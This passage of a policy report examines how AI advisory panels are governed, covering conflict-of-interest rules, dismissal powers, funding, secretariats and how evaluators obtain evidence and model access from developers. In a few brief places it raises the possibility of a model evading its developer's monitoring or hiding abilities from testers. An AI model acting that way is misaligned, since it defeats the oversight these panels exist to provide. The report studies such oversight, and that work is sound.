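The rule against employment by an AI provider is firmer, but the two texts that set it out differ on contracts. The call says a member may not have a contractual relationship with a provider. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), the binding text, bars only a relationship "which could affect their independence". The difference matters for professional testers, who often need a developer's cooperation to do their job. The panel member Marius Hobbhahn co-founded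 Apollo Research, which tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release in 2024. An absolute ban on contracts could exclude people with the experience the AI Office needs. The looser wording lets the Commission admit them but requires it to judge each contract. Publishing its reasons would make those judgements easier to trust.

The ban applies at the time of application and during the term of office, with no waiting period before or afterwards. Miles Brundage, another member, left OpenAI in October 2024, eight months before the Commission opened its call. Former employees can be among a company's best-informed critics, so recent employment is a poor guide to whether someone favours the company. Shares are a clearer concern, because a person who leaves an AI company may keep a stake in it worth far more than €10,000. The regulation requires such holdings to be declared and reviewed but does not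 ban them outright.

Even so, the Commission is stricter with this panel than with some of its other advisers. In June 2026 campaign groups asked it to revoke the appointment of its AI envoy, Jim Hagemann Snabe, because he chairs the supervisory board of the engineering company Siemens (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2026, *TI EU and civil society groups call on Commission*).

UN candidates also have to disclose financial, professional and personal interests when they apply and throughout their term. But Tucker and colleagues found no declarations by individual members in the panel's preliminary report. They compared this with three other international bodies. The European Medicines Agency runs a searchable public database of experts' declarations, and the World Health Organization discloses interests ahead of meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps its declarations confidential but has a standing committee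 to review them. Tucker and colleagues recommended that the UN publish full declarations and set up a similar committee, with rules on when a member must step aside.

Nobody outside the UN Panel has set conflict-of-interest rules for it. At the IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity, an assembly of governments decides this policy. Governments could not agree on detailed principles for the UN Panel, so its co-chairs and vice-chairs have to write the rules and then apply them to themselves and their colleagues, as Oweke pointed out. Britain's representative asked at the appointment vote that the members make their procedures public.

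In September 2026, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close links to donors who had also financed OpenAI and Anthropic. A grant from someone who once invested in a company is a much weaker tie than a salary from that company, and it does not show that anyone changed a conclusion. But because the UN had not published the declarations, the public learned of these links from a news story about conflicts of interest.

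Even a sensible statement can attract suspicion when its author works for an affected firm. At a UN event that month, journalists asked about a former Anthropic employee's warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Barral, the Google DeepMind executive, answered that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. The co-chairs, Bengio and Ressa, also appealed for calm discussion there. Barral may well have reached her view as independently as they did, but her employer benefits if people worry less, and listeners can't tell whether that influenced her answer.

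### Whether financial ties change votes

The best evidence on conflicts of interest comes from the FDA's advisory committees, because members' votes and financial ties are both on record. *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at Food and Drug Administration Drug Advisory Committee Meetings* (Lurie, Almeida and colleagues, 2006) covers 221 meetings of 16 committees between 2001 and 2004. At 73 per cent of the meetings, at least one voting participant disclosed a conflict. Of the members and voting consultants, 28 per cent disclosed one, but only 1 per cent of members stepped aside.

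Conflicts of interest were weakly linked to voting. In most of the meetings the team could test, leaving out the people with conflicts would have made the vote somewhat less favourable to the drug, but it would not have changed the majority at any meeting.

Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees*, analysed far more data, covering 15,739 votes by 1,379 people at 379 meetings from 1997 to 2011. She separated members with ties only to the company that made the drug (the sponsor) from those who also had ties to its competitors. Members tied only to the sponsor had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favour compared with members who had no ties. For members who sat on an advisory board for the sponsor alone, the odds were 4.97 times as high. If members without ties had an even chance of voting for the sponsor, the chance would be about 60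 per cent for the first group and 83 per cent for the second.

Members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors had 1.16 times the odds, close enough to 1 that it could easily be chance. One tie might matter more than many for several reasons. A consultant who works for three rivals gains little by favouring one, because a success for one client may cost another client sales. Someone whom every company wants to hire also depends less on any one of them.

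A less worrying explanation is that companies choose advisers who already believe in their products. In that case the payment did not cause the vote, and banning payments would not change it. Pham-Kanter compared voting records and could not assign ties at random, so her study cannot separate these explanations. The FDA had already screened out some people with large conflicts, so the results may understate what would happen without screening. The gap between 1.16 and 1.49 is also too small to safely treat several ties as harmless.

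The finding about single ties is more relevant to AI panels. An engineer with a salary and shares from one AI company is tied only to that company, and much more closely than a doctor who occasionally advises a drug firm. If a panel had to assess that company's model, the engineer's vote would be the main concern.

### Seating industry engineers or keeping them out

Industry experts can help an advisory body, as they have under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty through which governments phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The treaty's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel advises governments on which uses of these chemicals they can end, and how soon. Many of its experts have been engineers from companies that made or used the chemicals. They serve in a personal capacity, disclose their interests and withdraw from tasks where they have a conflict.

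In the late 1980s electronics manufacturers washed circuit boards with a solvent called CFC-113. Their engineers knew from factory trials that they could clean many boards with water-based products, or solder them in a way that left nothing to clean. Outside scientists could not have learned this as quickly. *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (Parson, 2003) gives the industry experts on these panels much of the credit for showing governments that they could make deeper cuts than they had thought possible.

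People who want industry engineers on AI panels can make a similar case. Staff at AI companies know how they trained a model, how its safeguards work and which tools bring out its best performance. A panel without that knowledge may approve a test that misses a dangerous ability. Zenner argued that the best researchers often have some ties to industry, through grants or testing contracts, and that this need not be a problem if enough members have none and the group as a whole is impartial. The IAP, a global network of science academies, found that the most competent people for its own study panels often hold positions that look like conflicts of interest, and decided it could not adopt rigid rules.

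ICCL's *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), a letter from an Irish civil-liberties group to the European Commission, argued that officials cannot manage conflicts of interest on the Scientific Panel and have to eliminate them. The group wrote that AI companies have spent heavily on think tanks and universities, so a panel with loose rules would fill up with people indebted to them. It also cited a March 2024 European court ruling in which a company successfully challenged a decision about a medicine because the process had not been objectively impartial. An AI company could use the same argument against an order to change or withdraw a model, whatever the order's scientific merits. ICCL suggested that if the Commission ran short of experts without conflicts, it could seat experts with conflicts on its separate advisory forum. Industry has seats on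 the forum that the Commission appointed on the same day as the panel, according to the Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

The ozone case is weaker support for including industry experts than it first appears. Governments had already committed to cutting the chemicals, so companies had good reason to find substitutes. Many firms took part, and an engineer from one could check another's claims. Frontier AI has only a few developers, so an expert from one would have to judge either their own employer's model or a direct rival's, and might see the rival's trade secrets.

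The evidence favours letting industry engineers help design test methods, with their interests on public record, but excluding them from decisions about individual models. Designing a test method is close to the work of the ozone engineers. Other laboratories can test whether a proposed method works, so an industry member who steers it in the wrong direction runs a fair risk of being found out. An opinion on whether one model poses a systemic risk is closer to an FDA vote, because outsiders cannot repeat the judgement and one company has a great deal to gain.

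A cooling-off period is one of several rules that fall between a full seat and a ban. It requires a person to wait some time after leaving a company before joining the panel, or after leaving the panel before joining a company. The wait weakens old loyalties and removes the temptation to please a future employer. The drawback is that AI changes quickly. At the doubling times that the UN Panel cited for software tasks, the tasks that leading models can complete would become 11 to 64 times as long during a two-year wait. An engineer could still follow published research, but would lose the inside knowledge that made them useful. A two-year wait therefore makes more sense for people who will judge particular models than for people who will design tests.

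Recusal, in which a member steps aside from a single case, works well when the member's conflict of interest is narrow. An employee of a frontier AI company would have to step aside from nearly every case about a frontier model, so the seat would have little value. The FDA's experience also suggests that members may seldom recuse themselves unless someone else makes the decision.

A third option is to let industry experts speak without giving them a vote. FDA drug committees include a non-voting industry representative. The EU panel can hold a hearing with outside stakeholders if at least three members ask for one, and it must publish who took part and what it concluded. This lets members question a company's engineers about how a model works and write their opinion after the engineers have left. The engineers may still leave out awkward facts, but giving them a seat on the panel would not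 prevent that.

### The power to dismiss

All these rules depend on members keeping their seats when their advice is unwelcome. In the United States, the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices recommends which vaccines people should have and when. On 9 June 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, dismissed all 17 of its members. He said the committee had too many conflicts of interest and that only replacing every member would restore public trust. Two days later he named eight replacements, some of whom had criticised vaccines or vaccine policy. In December the new committee voted to end its recommendation that every newborn receive a hepatitis B vaccine.

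The conflicts Kennedy cited had mostly disappeared by then. Kanter and colleagues reported in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2025 that the share of committee members declaring a conflict fell from about 43 per cent in 2000 to about 5 per cent in 2024. A government that wants different advice can cite conflicts of interest to justify replacing a panel, and the public is more likely to believe this if the panel has been careless about disclosure.

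Medical societies sued, and in March 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts suspended most of the new appointments and the votes the new committee had taken. The main issue was how Kennedy had chosen the replacements, because US law requires advisory committees to have a balanced membership. The ruling did not reinstate the 17 former members.

In Britain's best-known case, the home secretary, Alan Johnson, dismissed one person, David Nutt, a psychopharmacologist who chaired the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs. In a lecture published in October 2009, Nutt had argued that alcohol and tobacco were more harmful than cannabis, LSD and ecstasy, and had criticised ministers for putting cannabis in a stricter legal class against the council's advice. Johnson said Nutt could not both advise the government and campaign against its policy. Several other members of the council resigned in protest.

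Johnson had a better argument than Kennedy, because Nutt had spoken about both the ranking of drugs by harm, which is risk assessment, and their legal class, which is for ministers to decide. But Nutt had said in public what his council had already told the government, and advisers are of little use to the public if they may not repeat evidence that ministers have rejected. In 2010 the government published principles for its dealings with scientific advisers, which recognised their freedom to publish and debate their work, but ministers kept the power to dismiss them.

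Staggered terms are one of three safeguards that designers of advisory bodies usually suggest. Only some seats fall vacant in any year, so a new government cannot replace everyone at once. The vaccine committee already had staggered terms, and Kennedy's department said that without the dismissals the administration could not have appointed a majority until 2028. The terms were working as intended, but the secretary got round them because he could remove members at any time.

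Under a removal-for-cause rule, a minister may dismiss a member only for stated reasons, such as a hidden interest, a breach of confidentiality or a failure to do the work. Kennedy would then have needed evidence against each of the 17. The list of reasons has to be precise. If the list had included "loss of confidence", Johnson could have dismissed Nutt just as easily. A rule that public disagreement with policy is never a sufficient reason would have protected him.

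The third safeguard is to divide the appointments among several authorities. If Congress or the national academies had chosen some members of the vaccine committee and held the sole power to remove them, Kennedy could not have dismissed the whole committee. Dividing appointments would have helped Nutt only if dismissing the chair had required a second authority's consent. However, each authority may use its seats for its own political ends.

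The EU panel's rules provide for removal for cause. The Commission may dismiss an expert who resigns, loses their independence or breaks the confidentiality rules. The call added a vaguer ground, for members who are "no longer capable of contributing effectively". The AI Office may itself dismiss someone for breaching the independence rules, so the body that receives the panel's advice also judges its advisers' conduct. Giving that decision to an outside ethics committee would be safer.

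The Commission can influence members more easily through renewal. All 60 terms end together after two years, and it can decline to renew an awkward expert's term without giving a reason. Members who want to stay have a motive to be agreeable, even if nobody threatens them. Longer, staggered terms without renewal would remove that motive.

The Secretary-General proposes members of the UN Panel and the General Assembly appoints them. No single government can remove a member, so the United States could object to the panel but could not remove its members. But the resolution also contains no procedure for removing a member who has concealed an interest. All 40 terms end on 11 February 2029. The panel itself is less secure than its members, because the General Assembly may decide whether to continue the panel's terms of reference at a review in its eighty-second session. That session opens in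 September 2027, about halfway through the members' first term.

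## Who pays, and who does the staff work

A government that cannot dismiss an advisory body's members may still be able to stop their work by withholding money or staff. Most bodies get their money from voluntary donations, a public budget, sponsors who pay for one study at a time, or fees from the firms that a regulator oversees.

### Four ways to pay

The IPCC relies on a trust fund of voluntary contributions, nearly all from governments. In 2025 it received 3.8 million Swiss francs (CHF) and spent CHF 6.9 million, mostly to bring delegates from poorer countries to its meetings (IPCC, 2026). A donor can stop paying at any time without breaking a rule. Governments that give little also have leverage, because members try to agree on the budget by consensus. In October 2026 India, Iraq, Syria, Burkina Faso and Tunisia opposed discussing money before members had settled the dates of the next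 reports, according to Hindustan Times' *Ahead of COP31, an impasse over when the next big climate warning*. Members agreed on a 2027 budget in December but put off deciding the dates until March, according to Europa Press' *El IPCC sigue sin acordar el calendario de trabajo*.

The European Food Safety Authority has a budget of about €150 million a year, almost all of it from the EU's general budget. It does not charge companies for assessing their products, and no single government can withdraw its share. The European Parliament and the member states could cut the budget, but they would have to do so openly. They are more likely to weaken the authority gradually by giving it more work without more money.

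International bodies can get similar protection from assessed contributions, under which each government owes a fixed share, though a government can still refuse to pay. The UN climate convention, which is separate from the IPCC, funds its core budget this way. Abnett reported in *Countries agree 10% increase for UN climate budget* that nearly 200 countries had raised that budget to €81.5 million for 2026 and 2027, despite major cuts at other UN agencies.

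The US National Academies, which advise the American government on science, get no regular budget from Congress. Sponsors, mainly federal agencies, pay for each study, and before 2025 federal contracts brought in roughly $200 million a year. A sponsor helps set the question and can cancel the study, but does not choose the committee. In 2017 the Interior Department told the academies to stop a $1 million study of the health of people living near surface coal mines in Appalachia, after the committee had begun work. The Trump administration cancelled dozens of contracts in 2025, and the academies laid off staff.

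In the United States, fees from drug companies cover roughly two-thirds of the FDA's cost of reviewing medicines, including its advisory committees. In the 2026 financial year, a company paid about $4.7 million to file a new-drug application that included clinical trial data. Companies owe this fee whether or not the FDA approves the drug. Industry's leverage comes instead from negotiating with the FDA over the law behind the fees, which expires every five years. They agree the terms of renewal before Congress votes.

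The fees that drug companies pay the FDA come with deadlines for reviews. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008 that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. The FDA disputed some of their data. If they were right, the fees affected safety through the deadlines, without anyone paying for a favourable decision.

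### When the largest donor leaves

On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international organisations, including the IPCC and the UN climate convention (*Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties*, Federal Register, 2026). For the IPCC, the order mostly confirmed an existing break, since the administration had stopped funding it and kept the US delegation away from a meeting about a year earlier, according to E&E News' *The IPCC said humans cause climate change*.

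The IPCC (2025) recorded CHF 1.4 million from the United States in 2024, or 27 per cent of that year's contributions. The other donors gave CHF 3.8 million that year, almost exactly what the IPCC received from all donors in 2025, so nobody replaced the US contribution.

The United States also gave nothing in 2017, the first year of Trump's first term. The European Union, Britain, Sweden and Switzerland all gave much more that year than in 2016, and total contributions rose slightly, from CHF 4.4 million to CHF 4.6 million. Other donors made up the shortfall then, but that doesn't mean a body can count on them to do so again.

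The American withdrawal was only one cause of the shortage. While the United States was still paying, recorded contributions had already fallen from CHF 8.8 million in 2023 to CHF 5.3 million in 2024, mainly because the European Union's recorded contribution dropped from CHF 3.1 million to about CHF 40,000. Part of that drop comes from bookkeeping, since the IPCC often records a multi-year pledge in the year the donor makes it.

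Savings have kept the IPCC working. It began 2025 with CHF 17.8 million in cash, more than two and a half times what it spent that year. Its secretariat calculated that if contributions stayed at CHF 3.8 million and the IPCC spent as planned, the cash would run out by the end of 2028, before the current round of reports is complete. In March 2026 Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, said he had no "existential angst" about money, according to Inside Climate News' *Global Climate Panel Faces Strife, Potential Funding Crunch*. But the Pacific news service PINA reported that around June the IPCC had received only 19 per cent of its approved budget for the year. In October Skea warned that contributions of CHF 3.5 million a year put the reports at risk.

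The secretariat's harshest savings plan would balance the budget by holding every meeting online and ending translation. Delegates from poorer countries would lose the most, because the fund pays for their travel.

Losing staff hurt the IPCC sooner than losing money did. Governments pay for the small teams that support each of the IPCC's working groups, and in February 2025 NASA ended its contract with one of them. Dance (2025) wrote in *How Trump Could Be Derailing A Major Global Climate Report* that this left nobody to pull together a third of the next report. A unit in Malaysia has since taken on the work, with about CHF 900,000 from Australia, New Zealand, Norway, Sweden and the United States, whose share came from payments it had made in 2023 and 2024.

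In April 2025 NASA cancelled the contract of the consulting firm that helped to coordinate the US National Climate Assessment. Federal law requires the report, but a former author told Eos that "nothing's moving forward" without the people who organise it (*U.S. National Climate Assessment Likely Dead After Contract Canceled*, 2025).

### What a secretariat controls

Panel members usually have other jobs, so permanent staff search the literature, prepare summaries, write or edit drafts, collect comments and arrange meetings. Each of these tasks affects what the panel says. For example, the latest results on AI models tend to appear first in preprints and company reports, so a staff member who searches only peer-reviewed journals will miss many of them, and panel members may never learn that they exist.

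Whoever writes the first draft tends to decide how much space each subject gets, because a member with two free evenings can correct errors in a 60-page draft but is unlikely to reorganise it. And if staff allow five days for comments, members with assistants will send more of them than members who teach all week.

None of this requires bad faith. Good staff also remember what the panel decided two years ago and stop the most talkative member from dominating the text. But they have to answer to someone, and it matters whether that is the panel, the donor or the regulator receiving the advice.

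### Donors and staff of the AI bodies

The UN General Assembly told the Secretary-General to support the UN Panel "within existing resources", which meant borrowing staff from UN agencies. It also invited governments, companies and foundations to donate. A draft circulated during the negotiations (United Nations, 2025) did not require donations to be disclosed. The next draft required them to be public, and the final resolution kept that rule.

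In its preliminary report, the panel's secretariat thanked Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, part of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's philanthropic group, and wrote that the panel could not have done its work without its donors. The list gives no amounts, so readers cannot tell whether all four gave similar sums or one paid for nearly everything.

No AI company is on the list, although the resolution would allow one. The Global Solutions Initiative's *How to make the UN's AI modalities resolution count* warned that technology companies could gain political influence by sponsoring UN funds for AI training and infrastructure. The same risk applies to a scientific panel, whose findings could affect those companies' sales.

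The United Nations lists 21 people in the panel's secretariat. The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, whose head is also the UN's envoy on technology, coordinates it. Three people from the United Nations University, a UN research organisation, help with editing and drafting. They answer to the panel on substance and wording, and to the university on administrative matters. This division is sensible because the drafters' employer does not decide what the text says. If a UN official dislikes a paragraph, the drafters should take their instructions from the panel's members.

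The arrangement shields the drafters from UN officials, but they must keep to the secretariat's timetable and share their drafts with it, so officials can see sensitive passages early. The secretariat also includes nine "rapporteurs" from UN bodies such as the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO, which run AI programmes of their own. The rule on answering to the panel does not mention these rapporteurs. The drafters' jobs are tied to the United Nations University, which depends on voluntary contributions and an endowment. Trump's withdrawal order also names the university.

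Britain at first supplied the whole secretariat of the *International AI Safety Report*. Its AI Security Institute has since shared the work with Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded. The British institute therefore helps organise a report that assesses the science of AI testing. Bengio's control of the text guards against British influence, but it would not protect the report if Britain stopped paying.

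The EU Scientific Panel depends most on the body it advises. Under the European Commission's regulation, the AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, provide its secretariat. The secretariat manages conflicts of interest, checks that members do the tasks requested of them and handles requests from national authorities. It also proposes the panel's rules of procedure, which members can adopt only with the secretariat's agreement. The AI Office therefore shares a veto over the rules of a panel that may have to point out something the office has missed.

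The panel also depends on the Commission for pay. After consulting the panel's chair, the Commission may appoint a rapporteur to lead each task, along with two contributors. It pays them only if the AI Office requested the task. Members may begin other work on their own initiative, including a qualified alert about a dangerous model, but they are not paid for it.

Suppose a member suspects that a model can evade its developer's monitoring and needs ten days to gather the evidence and write it up. A professor with a light teaching load might manage that, but a self-employed tester would lose two weeks' income. A campaign group might gladly give an employee the time, but its priorities would then help determine which warnings the panel considers. The IPCC has a similar difficulty. *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026) reports that governments pressing for a later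 deadline said some scientists from poorer countries struggle to take time off for unpaid IPCC work.

The AI Office could adopt a member's idea as its own request and pay for it, but that leaves the choice with the AI Office. It would be better to give the panel a small pool of paid days to allocate itself. One day per member per year would cost €60,000 even at €1,000 a day. A fixed pool would also answer the objection that paying for such work encourages members to invent it.

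### What the institutes spend, and what a committee would cost

Evaluation institutes have very unequal resources. Britain's institute had about £66 million a year in 2025 and more than 100 technical staff. Congress let NIST spend up to $10 million on the US institute in 2024. Canada promised its institute C$50 million over five years, and Australia set aside A$29.9 million to launch one. The EU AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but many of them promote AI or enforce parts of the law unrelated to testing frontier models. These comparisons are rough because the figures come from different years and cover different things. The US institute has completed dozens of evaluations despite its smaller budget, which suggests that access to models matters at least as much as money.

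Independent advice costs much less than testing. The budget below is for a standing committee in Geneva with 20 members and ten staff. The travel rate and the 17 per cent for meeting costs are the IPCC's standard figures, and the share for administration is close to what the IPCC's secretariat pays. The other amounts are assumptions.

| Item | Basis | Cost per year (CHF) |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 10 posts at 200,000 | 2,000,000 |
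| Office, IT and administration | 25% of staff costs | 500,000 |
| Members' fees | 20 members, 30 days each, 1,000 a day | 600,000 |
| Travel | 20 members, 4 meetings, 4,000 a journey | 320,000 |
| Meeting costs | 17% of travel | 54,400 |
| Outside analysis and editing | Fixed sum | 300,000 |
| **Total** | | **3,774,400** |

The total is about a twentieth of the British institute's budget, and close to what the IPCC received in 2025. If each post cost CHF 150,000 instead, the committee would need about CHF 3.1 million. Staff and their offices make up two-thirds of the total, so not paying members would save only 16 per cent. That saving is not worthwhile if it means only people with generous employers can afford to serve. To keep operating after losing its largest donor, the committee would also need reserves, and two years' worth would be about CHF 7.5 million.

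### A levy on AI firms

Governments could make AI developers pay through a levy, much as the polluter-pays principle in environmental policy makes whoever causes a harm bear the cost of controlling it. The argument is that developers earn money from the models that create the need for assessment, so taxpayers, many of them in countries with no frontier developer, should not have to pay for it. A levy could also provide steadier income than donations. If the developers' combined revenue were CHF 20 billion, a rate of 0.02 per cent would raise CHF 4 million, enough for the committee in the example.

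The objection is that the committee would depend on the firms it assesses. The firms would hardly notice the cost at such a low rate, but funding the committee with a percentage of their revenue would give it a reason to want their sales to grow. If the committee issued a warning that delayed a popular model, its own budget could shrink. Lawmakers can avoid this by setting the committee's budget first and then dividing the bill among the firms.

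The EU already charges the largest online platforms and search engines for their supervision. Under the Digital Services Act, its law on online content, the Commission divides the cost of supervising them among the companies, up to 0.05 per cent of each one's worldwide annual profit. Two features of this fee would cause problems for AI. A company that makes a loss pays nothing, and some leading AI developers have made large losses. The Commission also both collects the money and spends it on its own supervisory work.

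Meta and TikTok challenged the fee, and in September 2025 an EU court ruled that the Commission had set out the method for calculating it in the wrong kind of legal act. The court kept the fees in force temporarily so that the Commission could correct the mistake. An AI levy would need its formula in the law from the start.

Britain's gambling levy separates the companies that fund research from the body that runs it. Betting companies used to fund research on gambling harm through voluntary donations, and some researchers refused the money because they did not trust its source. Since April 2025 the law has required operators to pay between 0.1 and 1.1 per cent of their takings, depending on the type of business. The levy is expected to raise about £100 million a year. The Gambling Commission collects the money, and UK Research and Innovation, the public body that funds British science, runs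 the research programme. A bookmaker that dislikes a study can no longer respond by giving less. Ministers can still change the rates, so the levy gives researchers less protection from the government than from the industry.

An AI levy on this model would work best if a tax authority collected it and a board with no role in regulating AI spent it. The greater obstacle is political, because most frontier developers are American and the Trump administration has threatened tariffs on countries that impose special taxes on American technology companies. Britain would take a particular risk, since its institute depends on those companies for access. The EU, which can demand information by law, is in a stronger position.

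## How the body gets evidence from private firms

Published evidence about a frontier model may not be enough to settle an advisory panel's question, because the developer holds the unreleased versions of the model, the results of its own tests, and the records of incidents in which the model did something it should not have done. The developer also stands to gain or lose from the panel's conclusion. Medicines regulators face the same problem, but a company cannot sell a new drug until it has given them its trial data. AI developers generally do not need permission to release a model, so a panel has to rely on what the law lets it demand and what the developer agrees to show.

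### Two verdicts on one weedkiller

Glyphosate is the world's most widely used weedkiller. In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified it as "probably carcinogenic to humans". That November EFSA, the EU's food safety authority, concluded that it was unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard.

IARC and EFSA reviewed different sets of studies when they assessed glyphosate. IARC considers only publicly available evidence, mainly journal papers and government documents. EFSA also had the full reports of unpublished animal studies, which manufacturers must submit when they apply for approval. IARC gave weight to studies of commercial weedkillers, which mix glyphosate with other chemicals, while EFSA's conclusion covered glyphosate alone.

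Charles Benbrook, an American agricultural economist who has testified for people suing glyphosate's manufacturer, measured a similar split between IARC and the US Environmental Protection Agency in 2019. On whether glyphosate damages genes, the US agency relied mostly on unpublished studies commissioned by companies, 99 per cent of which found no damage. IARC relied mostly on peer-reviewed studies, 70 per cent of which found damage. His figures don't show which body was right, because companies may choose tests that are unlikely to find damage, and journals favour positive findings over null ones.

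The different jobs of IARC and EFSA explain only part of their disagreement. IARC assesses hazard, which is whether a substance can cause cancer at some dose. EFSA also assesses risk, which is whether people are likely to be harmed at the doses they actually encounter, and it set a daily intake that it considered safe. But EFSA's statement about cancer was about hazard, so it contradicted IARC's.

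Critics of EFSA could not check its answer, because the company studies were secret. More than a million Europeans signed a petition that called for a ban on glyphosate and for approvals based on published studies. In March 2019 an EU court overturned EFSA's refusals to release the cancer and toxicity studies. The EU passed new transparency rules the same year, and they have applied since March 2021:

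- Companies must notify EFSA of the studies they commission for an application, so they cannot quietly drop one that turns out badly.
- EFSA publishes the studies while it is still working on its assessment, and anyone may comment or send in other data.
- A company that wants to keep part of a study secret has to justify this, and EFSA decides.
- In exceptional cases of serious controversy, the Commission can ask EFSA to commission a study of its own to verify a result.

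The first rule addresses a problem seen in pesticide regulation. The Swedish researchers Axel Mie and Christina Rudén reported in 2023 that companies had given American authorities 35 studies of how pesticides affect the developing brain, but had not given nine of them to the EU.

Requiring developers to register each safety test before running it would also work well for AI, because a panel would know which results to ask for. Requiring full publication would work less well. Publishing a toxicity study harms nobody, but a published AI test may include instructions for getting dangerous help out of a model. Developers may also train their next model on the published questions, by accident or on purpose, and the test would then mostly measure memorisation.

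### What each level of access can support

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes access to the model, information about it, and time to study it. An assessor can have plenty of one and little of another. The table combines this scheme with other kinds of evidence that evaluators have used.

| What assessors get | A claim it can support | What they still can't tell |
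|---|---|---|
| Published reports | The firm says it ran these tests and got these results | Whether the results are correct and complete |
| Queries to the model with its safeguards on | An ordinary user can get this dangerous help | Whether a model that refuses also lacks the ability |
| Queries to a "helpful only" version | The model has at least this much ability | Whether better elicitation would bring out more |
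| The model's internal workings, and permission to train it further | The model is unlikely to be hiding a large ability | How the firm guards and uses the model |
| Internal documents and incident records | The firm's public safety claims match its own records | Whether the records are complete |
| Conversations with staff | The firm follows its procedures in practice | What staff are afraid or forbidden to say |

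Testers need deeper access to show that a model can't do something dangerous than to show that it can. One clear demonstration is enough to show that it can, and an ordinary account may be all a tester needs to produce one. To show that it can't, the tester has to establish that a better prompt, more training or the removal of a safeguard wouldn't change the result.

A team at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 before its release in 2023. The team did not have access to the final version and could not fine-tune the model (train it further for a particular task). *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes a passage in which the team said it would need both to make a reliable judgement. The team has since become METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a separate non-profit that now does much of the outside testing of frontier models.

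A firm can give testers more than simple queries but less than full access by sharing some of the numbers behind a model's answers. One example is log-probabilities, which record how likely the model was to choose each possible next word. If the model gives a wrong answer, a tester can see whether it nearly gave the right one, and so needs fewer repeated trials to get a steady result. But as Charnock and colleagues acknowledge, a skilled outsider can use the same numbers to work out details of the model's size and design. Firms' worries about trade secrets therefore have some basis.

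Charnock and colleagues think that safeguards from other industries can probably deal with such risks. A firm can give testers temporary accounts, log what they do, or let them read documents only in a supervised room. Evaluators also need to secure their own systems. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes software that shows researchers transcripts only from models they have permission to study. METR's *Updates* record two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's systems. METR believes that they reached nothing sensitive. A panel of professors working on their own laptops would be an easier target. Anyone given access must also have a duty to contain the model. KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* reported that tests in the summer of 2026 reached the real systems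 of outside organisations.

Time is often the tightest limit on outside evaluation. Some outside evaluators have had more than 20 working days with an unreleased model, and others have had none. Charnock and colleagues note that the British institute and Apollo Research had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. That is long enough for the institute's quick automated tests, but not for its standard round, which can take one to two weeks.

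The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not define the term. Charnock and colleagues suggest simple queries may be enough for a minor update. They recommend partial access to the model's internals and substantial information about it for a large jump in ability, and full access when a decision to release depends on the result. By that standard, a panel advising on whether to withdraw a model should not rely mainly on a week of queries.

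### How the EU panel can obtain a firm's documents

The EU Scientific Panel is the only one of the main AI advisory bodies with a legal route to a firm's confidential records, but it cannot request them from the firm directly. For example, the panel might want a developer's incident records when advising on whether a model can evade that developer's monitoring. The European Commission's regulation on the panel and *Article 91* of the AI Act set out the steps for requesting the records, and the request can fail at each step.

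1. **A rapporteur asks.** Only the member appointed to lead the task can make the request. Members who have started work on their own initiative may have no appointed rapporteur, and then nobody can ask.
2. **At least a third of the panel authorises it.** With 60 members, that means 20. Some may disagree, and others may be too busy to reply.
3. **The rapporteur justifies it.** The request has to show that the task is impossible without the information and that it asks for no more than the task needs. This is hard to prove about documents the rapporteur has never seen.
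4. **The AI Office judges whether the request is necessary and proportionate.** It has to consider the firm's trade secrets, and it can refuse if it gives reasons. It has two weeks from receiving a complete request, but if it asks for more details, the request does not count as complete until they arrive.
5. **The Commission decides whether to send the demand.** The law says that it "may" do so, and sets no deadline. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the firm.
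6. **The firm answers.** It must supply the information by the date in the demand, and the Commission can fine it for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. The firm may still read the question narrowly.
7. **The rapporteur promises to protect the information.** This includes a declaration to use it only for the stated purpose. The AI Office can refuse access at this point if it foresees a risk to security or confidentiality.
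8. **The rapporteur and contributors read it.** Nobody else on the panel may see it, and their access is for a limited time, although they can ask for an extension.

The regulation provides no appeal if the AI Office refuses a request. The Office must regularly report the requests it receives and its decisions to the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives. These reports might embarrass the Office if it refused every request, but they would not get the rapporteur the records.

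A more serious weakness is that, with the usual two contributors, only three of 60 people would see the records. If the three conclude that the model is dangerous, most of the votes needed for a qualified alert would have to come from members relying on their colleagues' account. Restricting access makes leaks less likely, but three people can easily share a blind spot.

The panel can request documents and information in this way, but not the model itself. Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the AI Office may evaluate a model if the documents are insufficient or if it is investigating a systemic risk. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, through a software interface or other technical means, and the Commission may appoint panel members to do the testing.

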